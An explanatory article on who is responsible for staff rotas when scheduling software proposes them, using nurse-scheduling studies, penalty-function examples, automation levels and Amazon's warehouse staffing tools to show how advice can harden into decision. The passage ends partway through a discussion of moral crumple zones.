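# Human responsibility for staff scheduling when AI assists the planner

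## How a staff schedule is made and where software comes in

A staff schedule, or rota, is a plan of who works when, and often where and on which task, over the coming weeks. Hospitals, shops, warehouses, call centres and bus depots all use them. The planner is the person who draws up or approves the schedule, usually a manager close to the work, such as a ward manager, store manager or dispatcher. Each entry is an allocation decision about who works which shift, task or station. These decisions affect how much sleep employees get between shifts, who collects their children and, where pay depends on hours, how much they earn each month. They also affect whether enough people with the right skills are there to serve patients and customers.

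Planners have long made staff schedules with paper, spreadsheets and memory, and many still do. Increasingly, software forecasts how busy a workplace will be, proposes shifts and suggests who should work them, while the employer still describes the planner as the one who decides. Suppose such a schedule leaves a ward a nurse short on a Saturday night, or gives one person every late shift in December. The planner approved the schedule, but a program proposed it, head office chose the program's settings and an outside company wrote the code. Which of them is responsible, and for what, depends a good deal on how the schedule was made, because software does different jobs at several points in the process.

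### From forecast to repair

A schedule starts with a forecast of demand. A shop forecasts customers or sales by the hour, a call centre forecasts calls, and a hospital ward forecasts how much care its patients will need. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) reports that on most wards the manager prepares the plan monthly, four to ten weeks ahead, often still by hand with some help from planning tools. Rollwagen and colleagues built a prototype scheduling tool and tried it out with nurses and planners. It adds up the minutes of care that each patient requires under a German staffing regulation and forecasts the total, hour by hour, for the next 30 days. It also forecasts unplanned absences, such as sick leave, from past records. Software can help at this stage because, as Rollwagen and colleagues observe, planners who rely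 on experience and current indicators often neglect coming changes in demand and set staffing levels that are too uniform.

The next step turns demand into a number of people. The prototype divides the forecast minutes by 480, the length of an eight-hour shift. If the forecast for an early shift were 2,640 minutes, the result would be 5.5 nurses. Somebody has to decide whether to roster five or six, how many extra people to roster against likely sickness, and whether 480 minutes is a fair figure for a nurse who also takes breaks and hands over to the next shift. The figure may be fair if the care scores already allow for that time. A planner working by hand makes these judgements case by case, whereas a program applies one rule to every shift of the month, and the planner may see only the resulting headcount.

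Then someone has to decide when each shift starts and ends. Hospitals tend to use fixed shifts; the prototype uses early, late and night. Shops and call centres have more freedom, and software can fit their shifts closely to the forecast, for example by adding a four-hour shift over the lunchtime peak and dropping it on a quiet Tuesday. The employer pays for fewer idle hours, but employees may get shorter and less regular weeks.

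Assigning people to the shifts is what most people think of as scheduling, and it involves too many possibilities to check by hand. The prototype's test ward had 22 nurses. On each of 30 days, each nurse can work early, late, night or not at all, which gives 4 to the power of 660 conceivable schedules, a number with 398 digits. Nearly all of them are absurd, but even the sensible ones are too many for a person to inspect. Programs search only some of the possible schedules and stop at one that scores well.

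Tools differ in how much of this search they complete before the planner sees a result. Rollwagen and colleagues describe an earlier system, in use with 156 nurses, that generates complete shift plans. Their own prototype starts from an existing plan and suggests one change at a time, such as moving a nurse from an overstaffed early shift to a day off. The planner can accept or decline each suggestion. Both are forms of decision support, software that informs or recommends before a person chooses, but they leave the planner with quite different work. Judging whether one nurse should have Thursday off is much easier than judging a month of shifts for 22 people at a glance.

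After that the planner publishes the schedule. Software typically sends it to employees' phones and may let them offer and swap shifts. Some systems check a swap against the rules and approve it without a manager. Moving a shift after publication is more disruptive than editing a draft, because people have already booked childcare and train tickets.

The last step is repairing the schedule when something changes. If someone phones in sick at half past five for a shift that starts at six, a program can find staff who have the right qualification and enough rest, rank them and send them messages. Planners welcome help most at this stage, but they also have the least time to check the ranking. A ward manager who disagrees with a draft schedule six weeks ahead can try another, but one who has three names on a screen and half an hour to fill a gap will probably ring the first.

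### Constraints, penalties and two schedules

Scheduling software needs a way to tell a good schedule from a bad one. Designers start with hard constraints, which are rules that no acceptable schedule may break. The usual examples are qualifications and legal rest periods. A shift that requires an intensive-care nurse can't go to someone without the training. If the law requires eleven hours between shifts, the program rejects every schedule in which a nurse finishes a late shift at ten in the evening and starts an early one at six the next morning.

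Soft constraints are things a schedule should respect where it can, such as a nurse's wish for a particular Friday off, an even share of weekends, and staffing that matches the forecast. They conflict all the time, so the program weighs them against each other with a penalty function, which assigns a number of points to each breach and adds them up. The program then looks for the schedule with the lowest total.

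A ward might have two candidate schedules. Schedule A fills every shift but leaves three of one nurse's wishes unmet. Schedule B meets every wish but leaves one shift a nurse short. The penalty for a missing nurse is 10 points. The table gives each schedule's total for two different penalties per unmet wish.

| | Missing nurses | Refused wishes | Total at 1 point per wish | Total at 4 points per wish |
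|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule A | 0 | 3 | 3 | 12 |
| Schedule B | 1 | 0 | 10 | 10 |

The software recommends A at 1 point per refused wish and B at 4 points, although the ward, the nurses and the patients are the same in both columns. If a missing nurse adds *a* points and a refused wish adds *b*, A scores 3*b* and B scores *a*, so the software recommends A as long as 3*b* is smaller than *a*. With *a* at 10, the recommendation changes when *b* passes 3.33. Only the ratio matters, since weights of 100 and 10 rank the schedules the same way as 10 and 1. Whoever sets the weights has therefore shaped the choice before the planner sees it, and a planner who sees only the winning schedule cannot tell how close the scores were.

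The form of the function also reflects judgements. Suppose Schedule C fills every shift and refuses three nurses one wish each. At 1 point per refused wish, it scores 3, the same as A, which refuses one nurse three wishes. Most people would think A less fair, but a simple total ignores how refusals are distributed. A designer who cares about this can square each nurse's count before adding, so that A scores 9 (three squared) and C still scores 3 (one squared, three times). C now ranks better because the designer decided that spreading disappointment is better than concentrating it.

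Whether a rule is hard or soft matters even more than the weights. If the missing nurse in Schedule B takes the ward below a legal minimum, and the program treats that minimum as a hard constraint, it rejects B whatever the weights. If the minimum is soft, the program can still choose B when the penalty for refusing wishes is high enough. Designers have a practical reason not to make every legal rule hard. On a short-staffed ward, there may be no schedule that satisfies every rule, and the program would then return nothing. The nurse-scheduling prototype includes breaches of rules, such as a limit of five working days in a row, in the same penalty function as staffing gaps, and lists the remaining breaches for the planner. That seems reasonable, though it requires the planner to read the list.

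The prototype also gives a short reason for each suggestion, such as "reduction of overstaffing", based on the part of the penalty that the change reduces most. The planner can see from this which consideration contributed most to the suggestion, but not how heavily that consideration counts or who decided that it should.

### Who has a hand in it

Four parties shape a schedule. The employee states wishes and availability, works the resulting shifts, and usually can't see the weights. The planner approves the schedule and often knows things that no system records, such as a falling-out between two colleagues or a new starter who is certified but not ready to run a night shift. Head office (in a hospital, the administration) buys the software, sets the staffing budget, and often chooses the settings as well. The software supplier writes the program and ships it with default values, which may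 stay in place for years because nobody changes them. One person may be both planner and head office in a small café, while a planner in a retail chain may never have met anyone from head office.

Labour lawyers have begun to argue about how responsibility should be divided among those involved. In *Algorithmic Bosses Need Workers at the Negotiating Table*, Aloisi and De Stefano (2026) argue that employers should remain responsible for software they buy from outside, and that suppliers should also be answerable when a system is flawed. This would prevent an employer from avoiding responsibility by blaming the supplier. It is less helpful for dividing responsibility within the employer, where the store manager who pressed "approve" and the head office that set the penalties look like a single party to outsiders.

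### How common it is

Scheduling software is one form of what researchers call algorithmic management, the use of software to do all or part of what managers do, including assigning, scheduling, monitoring and evaluating work. *Implications of algorithmic management for work, employment and social dialogue* (Riso, Adăscăliței and Oosterwijk, 2025) traces the term to a 2015 analysis of ride-hailing platforms, where programs direct drivers in real time with little or no human involvement. It reports that in ordinary workplaces the software more often supports managers than replaces them. The software doesn't have to be AI. Some systems follow fixed if-then rules, which are easier to audit, and others learn patterns from data. The nurse-scheduling prototype combines the two approaches, forecasting demand with a machine-learning model and generating its suggestions with a set of rules.

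The broadest comparison between countries is *Algorithmic management in the workplace*, a 2025 survey of more than 6,000 firms by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy states. The polling company Ipsos did the fieldwork in the summer of 2024, and mid-level managers answered for workplaces of 20 or more people (Stan, 2026, *The AI Act may not reach most workplace surveillance*). The survey asked about 15 uses of software, grouped into instructing, monitoring and evaluating workers, and allocating work schedules is one of the four uses under instruction. The first four rows below come from the summary in the OECD's *How widespread is algorithmic management in workplaces?*, and the last row, on discipline, comes from Stan.

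| Share of firms with | United States | France, Germany, Italy, Spain | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one of the 15 tools | 90% | 79% | 40% |
| A tool to instruct workers | about 90% | 69% | 25% |
| A tool to monitor workers | about 90% | 67% | 32% |
| A tool to evaluate workers | about 90% | 35% | 11% |
| Software to sanction poor performance | 67% | 4% | 1% |

The top row counts a firm as an adopter if it does any one of the 15 things, which include merely collecting data about workers, so it doesn't give the share of firms that schedule staff by software. The second row is an upper limit for scheduling, since any firm that allocates schedules by software has an instruction tool by definition, but the true figure could be well below it. The lower rows show why scheduling should be kept separate from discipline. European firms commonly use software to instruct workers and hardly ever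 use it to punish them, whereas most American firms do both. American firms also use far more of these tools at once. According to the OECD's *AI and work*, 76 per cent of managers there report ten or more of the 15, against a typical three to five in Europe.

Sixty per cent of managers who use the tools told the OECD that their own decisions had improved, and they credited better information, greater speed and more autonomy. Yet nearly two-thirds had at least one concern. The most common, raised by 28 per cent, was unclear accountability when a decision turns out to be wrong, and 27 per cent said that they could not follow the software's logic. The survey covered every kind of algorithmic management, so it does not show how many planners have these concerns about scheduling in particular.

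Surveys of employees give lower numbers and separate scheduling more clearly from other functions. *Algorithmic management in European workplaces* (2026) uses a 2024 survey by Eurofound, the EU's agency for living and working conditions. In it, 19 per cent of EU employees say that a computer program monitors their performance, 18 per cent that one allocates their tasks and 10 per cent that one determines their working hours. Eurofound also links monitoring most consistently to poorer health and well-being, which is another reason to treat the three functions separately. The 10 per cent probably understates software's part in scheduling, because an employee who gets a rota from the ward manager may not know that a program drafted it. The wording of the question also affects the answer. Social Europe's *The Algorithmic Workplace* reports from another survey that 24 per cent of EU workers have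 their working time allocated automatically through digital devices.

The most recent figures come from the European Commission's Flash Eurobarometer of October 2026, which polled small, medium-sized and somewhat larger "mid-cap" companies. According to EUbusiness' *42 per cent of smaller European companies use AI* (2026), 42 per cent of them use AI or algorithmic management and another 21 per cent plan to. Thirty-six per cent use it to monitor performance and productivity, and 30 per cent for logistics, planning and staff scheduling. The Brussels Times' *EU firms embrace AI tools, but trust in workforce decisions falters* (2026) gives these as shares of the companies that already have such tools. If so, about 13 per cent of all the companies polled use them for logistics, planning or scheduling. Many describe their use as limited and experimental, and 49 per cent of companies do not trust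 such systems with decisions about staff.

In the same poll, 90 per cent of companies say that people make the decisions, and companies describe only 2 per cent of decisions as fully automated. These answers are self-reported and cover customer service, the most common use, as well as staffing. They also do not show how much the person did. A company whose ward manager saw only Schedule A and approved it could truthfully report that a person had decided.

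## When advice from software becomes a decision

The ward manager who approved Schedule A did decide in one sense, because no schedule would have gone out without that approval. This need for approval separates decision support, which leaves the choice to a person, from automated decision-making, in which the software's output takes effect unless someone stops it, or without anyone being able to stop it. A ward can tell which it has by asking what would happen if the planner went home ill and nobody stepped in. The nurses would get no new rota under decision support, but would get the software's rota under automated decision-making.

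The line between advice and decision is clear, but it concerns only the last step. A manager who approves every draft unread is using decision support, and so is one who rebuilds half of each draft. *Exploring nurse perspectives on AI-based shift scheduling* (Gerlach, Renggli and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with nurse leaders and nurses, who agreed that the final responsibility for schedules must stay with human planners. Employers can easily meet that demand on paper, and stay on the approved side of the line, by providing an "approve" button, regardless of how much the person pressing it can change.

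### A scale from advice to automation

Researchers who study how people work with machines have long treated automation as a matter of degree. The best-known scheme appears in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000), which adopts a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank drew up in the 1970s. At level 1 the computer gives no help with the decision. At level 2 it lists all the options, at level 3 it narrows them to a few, and at level 4 it suggests one. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the person approves. At level 6 it gives the person a limited time to veto before it acts. At level 7 it acts and then informs the person, at level 8 it informs the person only if asked, and at level 9 only if its own program calls for it. At level 10 it acts and ignores the person.

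Parasuraman and colleagues also separated four functions that a machine can take over: gathering information, analysing it, choosing what to do, and doing it. A system can be highly automated in one function and barely in another. This fits the usual engineering definition of automation. *Automation* (2003), a design standard from the US aviation regulator, the FAA, defines it as a device independently performing a function that a person used to perform. That function can be as small as adding up minutes of care, so the question "is our scheduling automated?" rarely has a single answer.

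The table applies the scale to scheduling tools. The levels in it refer to the decision about who works when.

| What the software does | Main function | Level | If the planner does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shows a forecast of demand | Analysis | 1 | No schedule goes out |
| Flags a shift that is short of staff | Analysis | 1 | The shift stays short |
| Proposes one change | Choice | 4 or 5 | The existing plan stands |
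| Proposes a whole plan | Choice | 4 or 5 | No schedule goes out |
| Publishes a plan unless the planner stops it | Choice and action | 6 | The software's plan goes out |
| Publishes a plan outright | Choice and action | 7 to 10 | The software's plan goes out |

At level 4, the planner has to enter any change they agree to, while at level 5 the software makes it after one click. Automated decision-making starts at level 6, where the planner's silence counts as consent. At that point the planner goes from making schedules to watching for bad ones. *Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human machine system performance* (2014), a human-factors paper, warns that turning active controllers into passive monitors can be a poor design choice, especially when others still hold the monitor responsible for the result.

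The scale is a useful start, but it misses some of the software's influence on schedules. A forecast counts as level 1 because it only informs. But if the planner sees only the resulting headcount, the software has in effect decided how many people will work, and the planner chooses who they are. The scale also puts a proposal to move one nurse on the same level as a proposal for the whole month, although a planner who approves the whole month with one click also accepts any entries they would have rejected individually.

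Some researchers in the field also doubt the scale. In a reply to Kaber, Jamieson and Skraaning agree that such models may not describe how operators of complex systems behave, and that the models' predictions often don't match what people observe in practice. A planner's behaviour depends on much more than the level, which describes what a designer has built.

A single product can also sit at several levels. Amazon Connect is call-centre software from AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing division. AWS's product page, *Respond to contact center changes faster with AI-powered capacity and workforce management*, describes supervisors forecasting, planning and scheduling in one application, which sounds like level 5 at most. After the schedule is published, the software does more by itself. According to CX Today's *How AWS Is Using AI To Transform Workforce Management*, it uses machine learning, business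 rules and labour law to automate responses to employees' requests, such as shift swaps. A swap that takes effect this way is at level 7 or above. Few people will mind if two employees trade shifts without a manager's approval when the trade breaks no rule, since approval would add little. Publishing the schedule itself matters more, and AWS's product page doesn't specify whether the software can do so without a supervisor's approval. It is therefore unclear whether the scheduling agents on sale in 2026 (programs that carry out several steps of a task on their own) publish shifts without approval. A buyer would need to check the publication settings, because the product's category does not reveal them.

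### Two tools that leave the last word to a manager

The 156-nurse system mentioned earlier writes complete schedules, but its designers call it decision support. *Explainable AI for Equitable Nurse Scheduling* (Shia, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes its introduction in eight departments of a Taiwanese teaching hospital. The study compared January to June 2023, when managers made the schedules by hand, with July to December, when they used the system. A machine-learning model estimates how much work each nurse can take on, and an optimiser then builds a month's schedule in about 13 minutes. The optimiser treats minimum staffing, rest between shifts, the mix of skills and a limit of five shifts in a row as hard constraints, and searches for the schedule that best balances fairness, preferences and fatigue.

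The average time spent on each monthly schedule fell from 32 hours to 6, and the error rate fell from 18.3 to 4.8 per cent. Night shifts were also shared more fairly. Nurses with less than three years' experience made up 26.9 per cent of the staff but had worked 42.1 per cent of the recorded night shifts, and with the system their share fell to 27.4 per cent. The study covered one hospital and had no comparison group, so other changes during the year may have contributed. Still, the results suggest that leaving schedules to managers' judgement can serve junior staff badly, and that a more automated tool is not necessarily worse.

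Managers using the system had up to six hours a month to check rosters, a fair amount of time. An average department had 19 or 20 nurses, so a 30-day roster had about 585 entries, and a manager who spent all six hours checking would have had about 37 seconds for each. Shia and colleagues attribute the fall in errors mainly to human verification, which the system's explanations made possible. But it's hard to know what the verification did, or how much the managers decided, because the article's main text gives no figure for how often they changed a proposed roster. One result suggests that rosters may have changed after the optimiser finished. The optimiser guarantees that no roster it generates breaks a hard constraint, yet the average schedule in the second half of the year still had 1.3 constraint violations. Managers' edits, sick leave or a different way of counting could each account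 for this.

People had a more visible influence on the settings. Four nurse managers and two specialists in clinical computing agreed on the weights: 0.30 for an equal workload, 0.25 for preferences, 0.20 for the mix of skills, 0.15 for compliance with the rules and 0.10 for efficient staffing. Managers outside this group worked with weights they had not chosen. When the researchers reran the same months with efficiency at 0.30 and both workload and preferences at 0.20, the share of preferences met dropped from 84.6 to 74.8 per cent. A committee of 13, including one elected nurse, reviewed warnings about fairness every month.

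Duckworth, Zlatev and colleagues (2025), in *Optimising task allocation to balance business goals and worker well-being*, gave the manager a more definite role. Their model allocates a day's work among financial analysts who check trading data for errors. It estimates how long each analyst would take on each task, how likely the analysts are to finish, which kinds of task they prefer, and which tasks are likely to reveal a real error, since chasing false alarms is dull. If there is clearly too much work for the day, the program warns the manager, who can remove or split tasks before it allocates anything. The manager then reviews and amends the proposed allocation before it goes to the team, and "has final say". In the test case, 65 tasks for 10 analysts fit on one chart. A manager who sees an urgent task late in one analyst's day can swap it with the first task in a colleague's.

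Duckworth and colleagues found that their program's allocations made the team at least ten million times more likely to finish everything than simulated managers' allocations did. The simulated managers followed one of two crude rules: give each task to the fastest analyst until that person is full, or give everyone about the same number of tasks. A real manager would notice long before the end that the fastest analyst had too much to do. The comparison supports using an optimiser for a first draft, but it provides no evidence about what managers do with the draft, because no manager took part.

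Both tools belong at level 4 or 5. The financial tool gives the manager a smaller plan, an earlier chance to step in and an explicit right to amend. The hospital tool has had six months of real use. Neither study reports how often managers tried to change a proposal and succeeded, which is the most relevant figure for judging who made the decision.

Duckworth and colleagues expect managers' amendments to lower the allocation's score, but they still want managers to make them, because managers know things that aren't in the model. An optimiser picks the best plan it can find by its own measure, so nearly any change will look worse by that measure, even when it corrects a mistake. If head office judges managers by the optimiser's score, it will count good amendments as losses.

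### How advice hardens

Head office can narrow a planner's choice considerably without changing the tool's label, and the least conspicuous way is to set defaults. An undated AWS account of labour planning at more than 100 Amazon sort centres in North America describes a weekly routine built around defaults. Each Monday, the ALAP platform calculates 31 inputs to the labour plan, such as attendance and parcels handled per hour, for every day and shift of the next 13 weeks. On Tuesday, staff at each site review the figures and submit overrides where they disagree. Small overrides go through automatically, and a regional manager approves or denies the larger ones on Wednesday. On Thursday, a planning analyst publishes the figures with one click, and another program uses them to calculate how many workers to bring in and when to offer extra hours or time off.

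Although people take part in every stage of this routine and a person publishes the result, no site manager will form a view on all 2,821 values for each shift (31 inputs a day for 91 days). The calculated value stands if nobody objects or if the regional manager denies the objection, so most of the plan will consist of figures that nobody actively chose. That may be sensible for a figure such as next month's expected attendance on a Tuesday, but it means a site manager's signature on the plan is little evidence that the manager considered any particular number in it.

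Managers will also let doubtful entries stand more often when the plan is harder to change. Suppose a ward manager gives one nurse Thursday off and the late shift falls below its minimum. Someone else has to come in, and that person may now have worked six days in a row. Some tools recalculate the rest of the roster around the manager's change within minutes. The Taiwanese system, for example, could produce an emergency reschedule in five to eight minutes. Other tools mark the new breach in red and leave the manager to fix it, which may cause a third problem on Friday. Approving the original draft takes one click with either kind of tool.

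Whether people can reject a recommendation also depends on how much time they have. A right to veto within 48 hours is of little use to a manager who is on leave. If recommendations arrive every few minutes, the planner may have no realistic chance to think about most of them, even though each has a "decline" button.

Recording overrides has good and bad effects. Before ALAP, Amazon's site managers and analysts agreed on changes in video calls, and nobody kept a systematic record. The platform now stores who changed a value, when they changed it, the old and new values, and a code for the reason. Engineers can use such a log to find what their model is missing, and a manager can use it later to show why a site had extra staff. A regional manager can also use it to see who overrides most. Accepting a recommendation needs no reason code, so it is easier on a busy day, and it is also less likely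 to invite questions.

Targets can also pressure planners to accept the software's advice. If head office wants fewer overrides, each one counts against the planner, whether or not it was right. The number may fall because the software improved or because planners stopped bothering to override it, and head office can't tell which from the count alone. A target for outcomes, such as fewer understaffed shifts, would leave planners free to accept or reject the advice.

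Technical limits are the strictest measure. Suppose software recommends ten people for a packing area and lets the manager go one higher or lower. A manager who is sure the area needs thirteen can't schedule them, so the software has made that part of the decision, even though the screen still offers a choice. Some limits protect employees from both the planner and the software, such as a block on schedules that break the law on rest periods. But a limit meant only to keep the result close to the recommendation depends on the claim that the recommendation is usually better, which an employer can test (see the later section on when overriding helps).

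### Amazon's warehouse staffing software

Amazon has used most of these measures, and reports describe in unusual detail how it did so. Bloomberg Businessweek reported in 2021 that warehouse managers used to work out how many people each station needed with Excel and their own instincts. From about 2014, Amazon flew its spreadsheet experts to Seattle, where engineers turned their methods into a program called AutoFlow. Early versions recommended placing half an employee at one station and half at another.

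In the spring of 2019, executives told managers at BFI4, a large Amazon warehouse near Seattle, to rely on AutoFlow's recommendations, which refreshed every 15 minutes. The managers could override the program if they saw something going wrong, but they were mostly told to leave it alone. Evan Shobe, who ran the shipping department at the time, described the message as "let the train run into the wall and let them learn from it". He believed the department's own staff would have done better than the software. At first the program overreacted to small changes in demand, sending workers to new stations and then back a couple of hours later. It improved over time, and Amazon moved troubleshooting from the individual warehouses to an office in Arizona where staff monitor several buildings at once.

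Nothing in this account suggests that Amazon disabled the override. AutoFlow may have stayed at the same level on the ten-level scale, while an instruction from above took away much of the managers' real freedom to depart from its recommendations. Amazon had a reason for the instruction, since engineers learn little about a program's faults if experienced managers quietly correct them. But learning this way burdened the workers who walked back and forth and the managers who had to watch mistakes they believed they could have prevented.

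Some newer tools are designed to go further. In June 2026 Business Insider reported on Full Facility Load Balancing, a system Amazon was testing in its warehouses. According to a summary in the e-commerce newsletter Shopifreaks, *Amazon is testing software that automatically reshuffles warehouse workers in real time* (2026), the system rechecks staffing about every three minutes and flags workers to move from overstaffed spots to busier ones. Internal documents listed projected savings of nearly 7 million labour hours and $193 million a year. That is about $28 an hour, so most of the expected savings seem to come from labour Amazon would no longer need. Any savings would depend on managers following the system's advice. Amazon called the figures inaccurate and said they came from hypothetical models.

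A tool that rechecks the schedule every three minutes does so 200 times in a ten-hour shift. If a quarter of those rechecks produced a suggestion and a manager took two minutes to consider each one, the manager would spend an hour and forty minutes of the shift considering suggestions. The real rate may be much lower. But the more often the tool updates, the more a manager has to rely on a general habit of trusting or distrusting it instead of judging each suggestion.

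In July Business Insider followed with a second article, based on internal documents and Slack messages. IT之家's *亚马逊仓库自动化遇阻* (2026), a detailed summary on a Chinese technology site, describes two further systems: DOPLERS, which calculates staffing plans, and Right Link Station, which records when workers in support roles sign in. Amazon had planned to introduce its labour-management tools at dozens of North American sites, but some managers kept declining the recommendations or asked engineers to switch off the automatic controls. Broadly, they said the software missed things they could see on the warehouse floor.

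Amazon's internal planners wrote in one document that good recommendations were necessary but insufficient, because manual changes and old habits would weaken even the best model unless the system enforced its results. They planned to track overrides more closely and to restrict how far managers could depart from the recommendations. According to Shopifreaks' *Amazon warehouse managers keep overriding its automated staffing software* (2026), the goal for 2026 in the roadmaps was "hard enforcement". The planners' measures of success for that year included fewer manual interventions in staffing.

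According to another of the documents, Amazon could not measure the algorithm's accuracy without enforcement. This is partly right, because if the software recommends ten people and the manager sends twelve, nobody finds out how ten would have coped. But if Amazon enforced every recommendation, it would never learn how the manager's twelve would have done. It could learn about both by enforcing the recommendations on randomly chosen shifts and letting managers decide on the others. That is a reason for a temporary experiment, but it doesn't justify permanent limits or treating every override in the meantime as a bad habit.

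An Amazon spokesperson said the article's central premise was wrong. The spokesperson said the company was testing the technology in a small number of US warehouses, and that managers remained responsible for final staffing decisions while the software gave them better information. According to Amazon, some of the article's material came from an early planning document that recorded isolated observations from the pilot and did not reflect how the system now works. The company said the Slack channel had only a few managers in it and existed to collect feedback. It also said it would adjust the system in response to tests and employees' comments before using it more widely.

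The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. The documents record what some people at Amazon intended, and the spokesperson described what managers can do now. Managers may well make the final decisions during a pilot even if its planners hope to restrict those decisions later. Amazon had also tested enforcement at least once. Soon after the first test began, a warehouse manager asked for enforcement to be turned off, and a product manager suspended it a few minutes later. While it was on, the product team had the power to override the software, and the warehouse manager could only ask. In August, BGR's *Amazon's AI Warehouses Are Struggling With A Real Human Problem* still described the stricter controls as something Amazon planned to introduce.

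If Amazon does introduce them, it could still say that managers make the final decisions, but this would be accurate only for choices inside the permitted range. For choices outside it, the tool would have moved from about level 5 to level 7 or higher, even though its name and its user's job description had stayed the same.

### How often, and at what cost?

To judge whether software is advising or deciding, it is more useful to ask how often the planner could have changed the outcome, and how much time or trouble that would have caused, than to rely on the label. Many tools record an override rate, but it does not measure this. Suppose two store managers each receive 100 recommendations and change two. The first disagreed with only those two. The second disagreed with 20 but left 18 unchanged because there was no time, or because the regional manager had complained about recent changes.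 Both have an override rate of 2 per cent, even though the first changed every recommendation that seemed wrong and the second changed only a tenth of them.

An employer that wants to know whether its software is giving advice or making decisions must find out how often planners disagree with it. Software doesn't normally record disagreements that don't change the schedule. The employer can ask planners to write down their own choice for a small sample of shifts before they see the recommendation, then compare those choices with the published schedule. If a planner hardly ever disagrees, the employer can instead test the process for objecting by having the planner request changes to a few ordinary entries and checking whether the changes go through and how long they take.

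Changing an entry in the software's proposed schedule takes time, and it may also require a written reason or a call to a superior, or worsen a figure in the planner's next appraisal. Suppose each change takes 12 minutes and a manager sees ten entries worth changing. Fixing them all would take two hours, so the manager will probably fix only the two or three that could leave the store short-staffed. The others are likely to matter a great deal to one employee and hardly at all to the business, such as a shift that ends after the last bus.

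By this measure the tools in this section differ considerably, although their owners or designers describe nearly all of them as help for a human decision-maker. At BFI4 in 2019, managers could have changed almost any recommendation, but only by going against their instructions. In Amazon's sort centres, a small override requires little more than a reason code, while a large one depends on a regional manager, who then shares in the decision. Under hard enforcement, a manager could not obtain any change beyond the limit. The financial-services model should allow almost any change with a few clicks, provided the employer leaves it as Duckworth and colleagues designed it. In the Taiwanese hospital, managers seem to have had enough time to make changes, but nobody has reported how many they wanted to make or how many they made.

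## What makes someone responsible for a schedule

When Amazon's spokesperson said that managers remained responsible for final staffing decisions, "responsible" could have meant any of five things. Someone who draws up a rota by hand is usually responsible in all five senses, so nobody needs to tell them apart. Software tends to separate them, so a ward manager can be responsible for a bad rota in one sense and not in another.

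In the weakest sense, people are responsible for whatever their actions helped cause, whether or not they did anything wrong. If a ward is one nurse short on Saturday night, the causes include the planner who approved the rota, the program that proposed it, the colleague who phoned in sick, and the virus she caught.

Responsibility can also mean the duties of a job. A ward manager has to make sure the ward has a workable rota, whoever or whatever drafts it. The job can make someone responsible for an outcome they had no part in, such as a rota a deputy approved while the manager was on holiday.

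Answerability is the duty to reconsider a decision and give reasons for it to the people it affects. The duty applies even when no one is at fault. A nurse who asked for three days off and got none can fairly ask why, even if no better rota was possible. The manager meets the duty by looking at the rota again and explaining the decision, and doesn't have to change it.

People are blameworthy if they deserve criticism for what they did. Liability, the legal duty to bear the consequences of a decision, is a separate matter. A manager who gives every late shift to a colleague she dislikes deserves blame, though she may not have broken any law. An employer may have to compensate someone for a manager's mistake even if it chose, trained and supervised that manager well.

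An employer that calls a manager responsible for a rota usually means that the rota is part of the manager's job. An aggrieved nurse who says the same usually means that the manager is to blame. Having the job isn't enough to make the manager blameworthy, because blame has its own conditions.

### Control and knowledge

Aristotle thought that we blame people for what they do voluntarily and excuse what they do under force or through ignorance. Most later philosophers have kept some version of this view as two conditions for blame.

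The control condition requires that the person could have changed the outcome by taking a step others could fairly expect of them. A planner who could have fixed a shift in two minutes had more control over it than one who would have had to defy a regional manager to do so.

The knowledge condition requires that the person knew what they were doing and what would probably follow, or should have known. Ignorance is an excuse only if it isn't the person's own fault. If the software lists the rules that a rota breaks and the planner never opens the list, not knowing about the breaches is a poor excuse.

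Both conditions come in degrees, and so does blame. Blame also requires that the person did something wrong. On a short-staffed ward, every possible rota may disappoint somebody. A planner who picks the least bad one has done nothing wrong, though someone still owes the disappointed nurse an explanation.

### The argument for tools that only advise

Many people think that an employer can keep responsibility with the right people by buying an assistance-only tool, which cannot put an allocation into effect itself. Briône, of the Involvement and Participation Association, gives a clear practical statement of this view in a policy paper for Acas, the public body that advises on workplace relations in Great Britain. He recommends that algorithms advise line managers and work alongside them but not replace them, and that a human manager always have final responsibility. A disclaimer says that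 the paper is neither guidance from Acas nor an endorsement.

The reasoning behind the recommendation runs roughly as follows:

1. An assistance-only tool cannot put a schedule into effect, so the planner has the final say.
2. Whoever has the final say over a schedule controls the outcome.
3. A planner who reads a schedule before approving it can know what they are approving.
4. Whoever controls an outcome, and can know what they are doing, is responsible for it.
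5. So responsibility for the schedule stays with the planner.

The argument is attractive because we reason this way about human advisers. If a ward manager asks an experienced colleague to draft the rota and then signs it, the manager can't disown it when it goes wrong. It also fits how some planners work. Briône reports that store managers often leave the automatic scheduling in Percolata, a program for shops, unused. They take its forecast of customer numbers and make up the rota themselves. Those managers plainly control their rotas, and most of the responsibility is theirs. (Percolata's founder thinks the software would do the job better, and makers of such programs report that some managers avoid them to keep personal control over who gets which shift. A responsible human is no guarantee of a fair rota.)

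The argument's doubtful steps are its assumptions that a planner who has the final say over a schedule controls it, and that a planner who reads a schedule understands it. The argument also doesn't support its conclusion if the conclusion means that responsibility stays with the planner alone.

Briône seems to see the problem with control. Elsewhere in the paper, Briône says that the responsible manager should be able both to overrule individual decisions and to request changes to the source code. This requires much more than a final say. A store manager who can move a shift but can't get the program changed meets only half of the condition. By that standard, many planners are not responsible for the schedule, even though their employers say they are.

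### A final say with little control

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) examines accidents in which people had formal authority over a machine but much less real control. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technical system's reputation.

One case is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct reading of the water in the steam generator tank, so the operators judged the level from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded there was too much water and shut off the backup pumps. For weeks, plant managers had put up with the clogging that started the trouble. Within two weeks of the accident, the *Los Angeles Times* blamed it mainly on human error in a front-page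 headline.

In the 2009 Air France crash, ice blocked the airspeed sensors and the autopilot handed control to the pilots. One of them pulled the nose up when it should have gone down. The angle soon became so extreme that the computer rejected the readings as invalid and the stall warning stopped. Whenever a pilot lowered the nose, the readings became valid again and the warning came back. A ward manager faces a very mild version of this problem when a good correction to the schedule worsens the optimiser's score.

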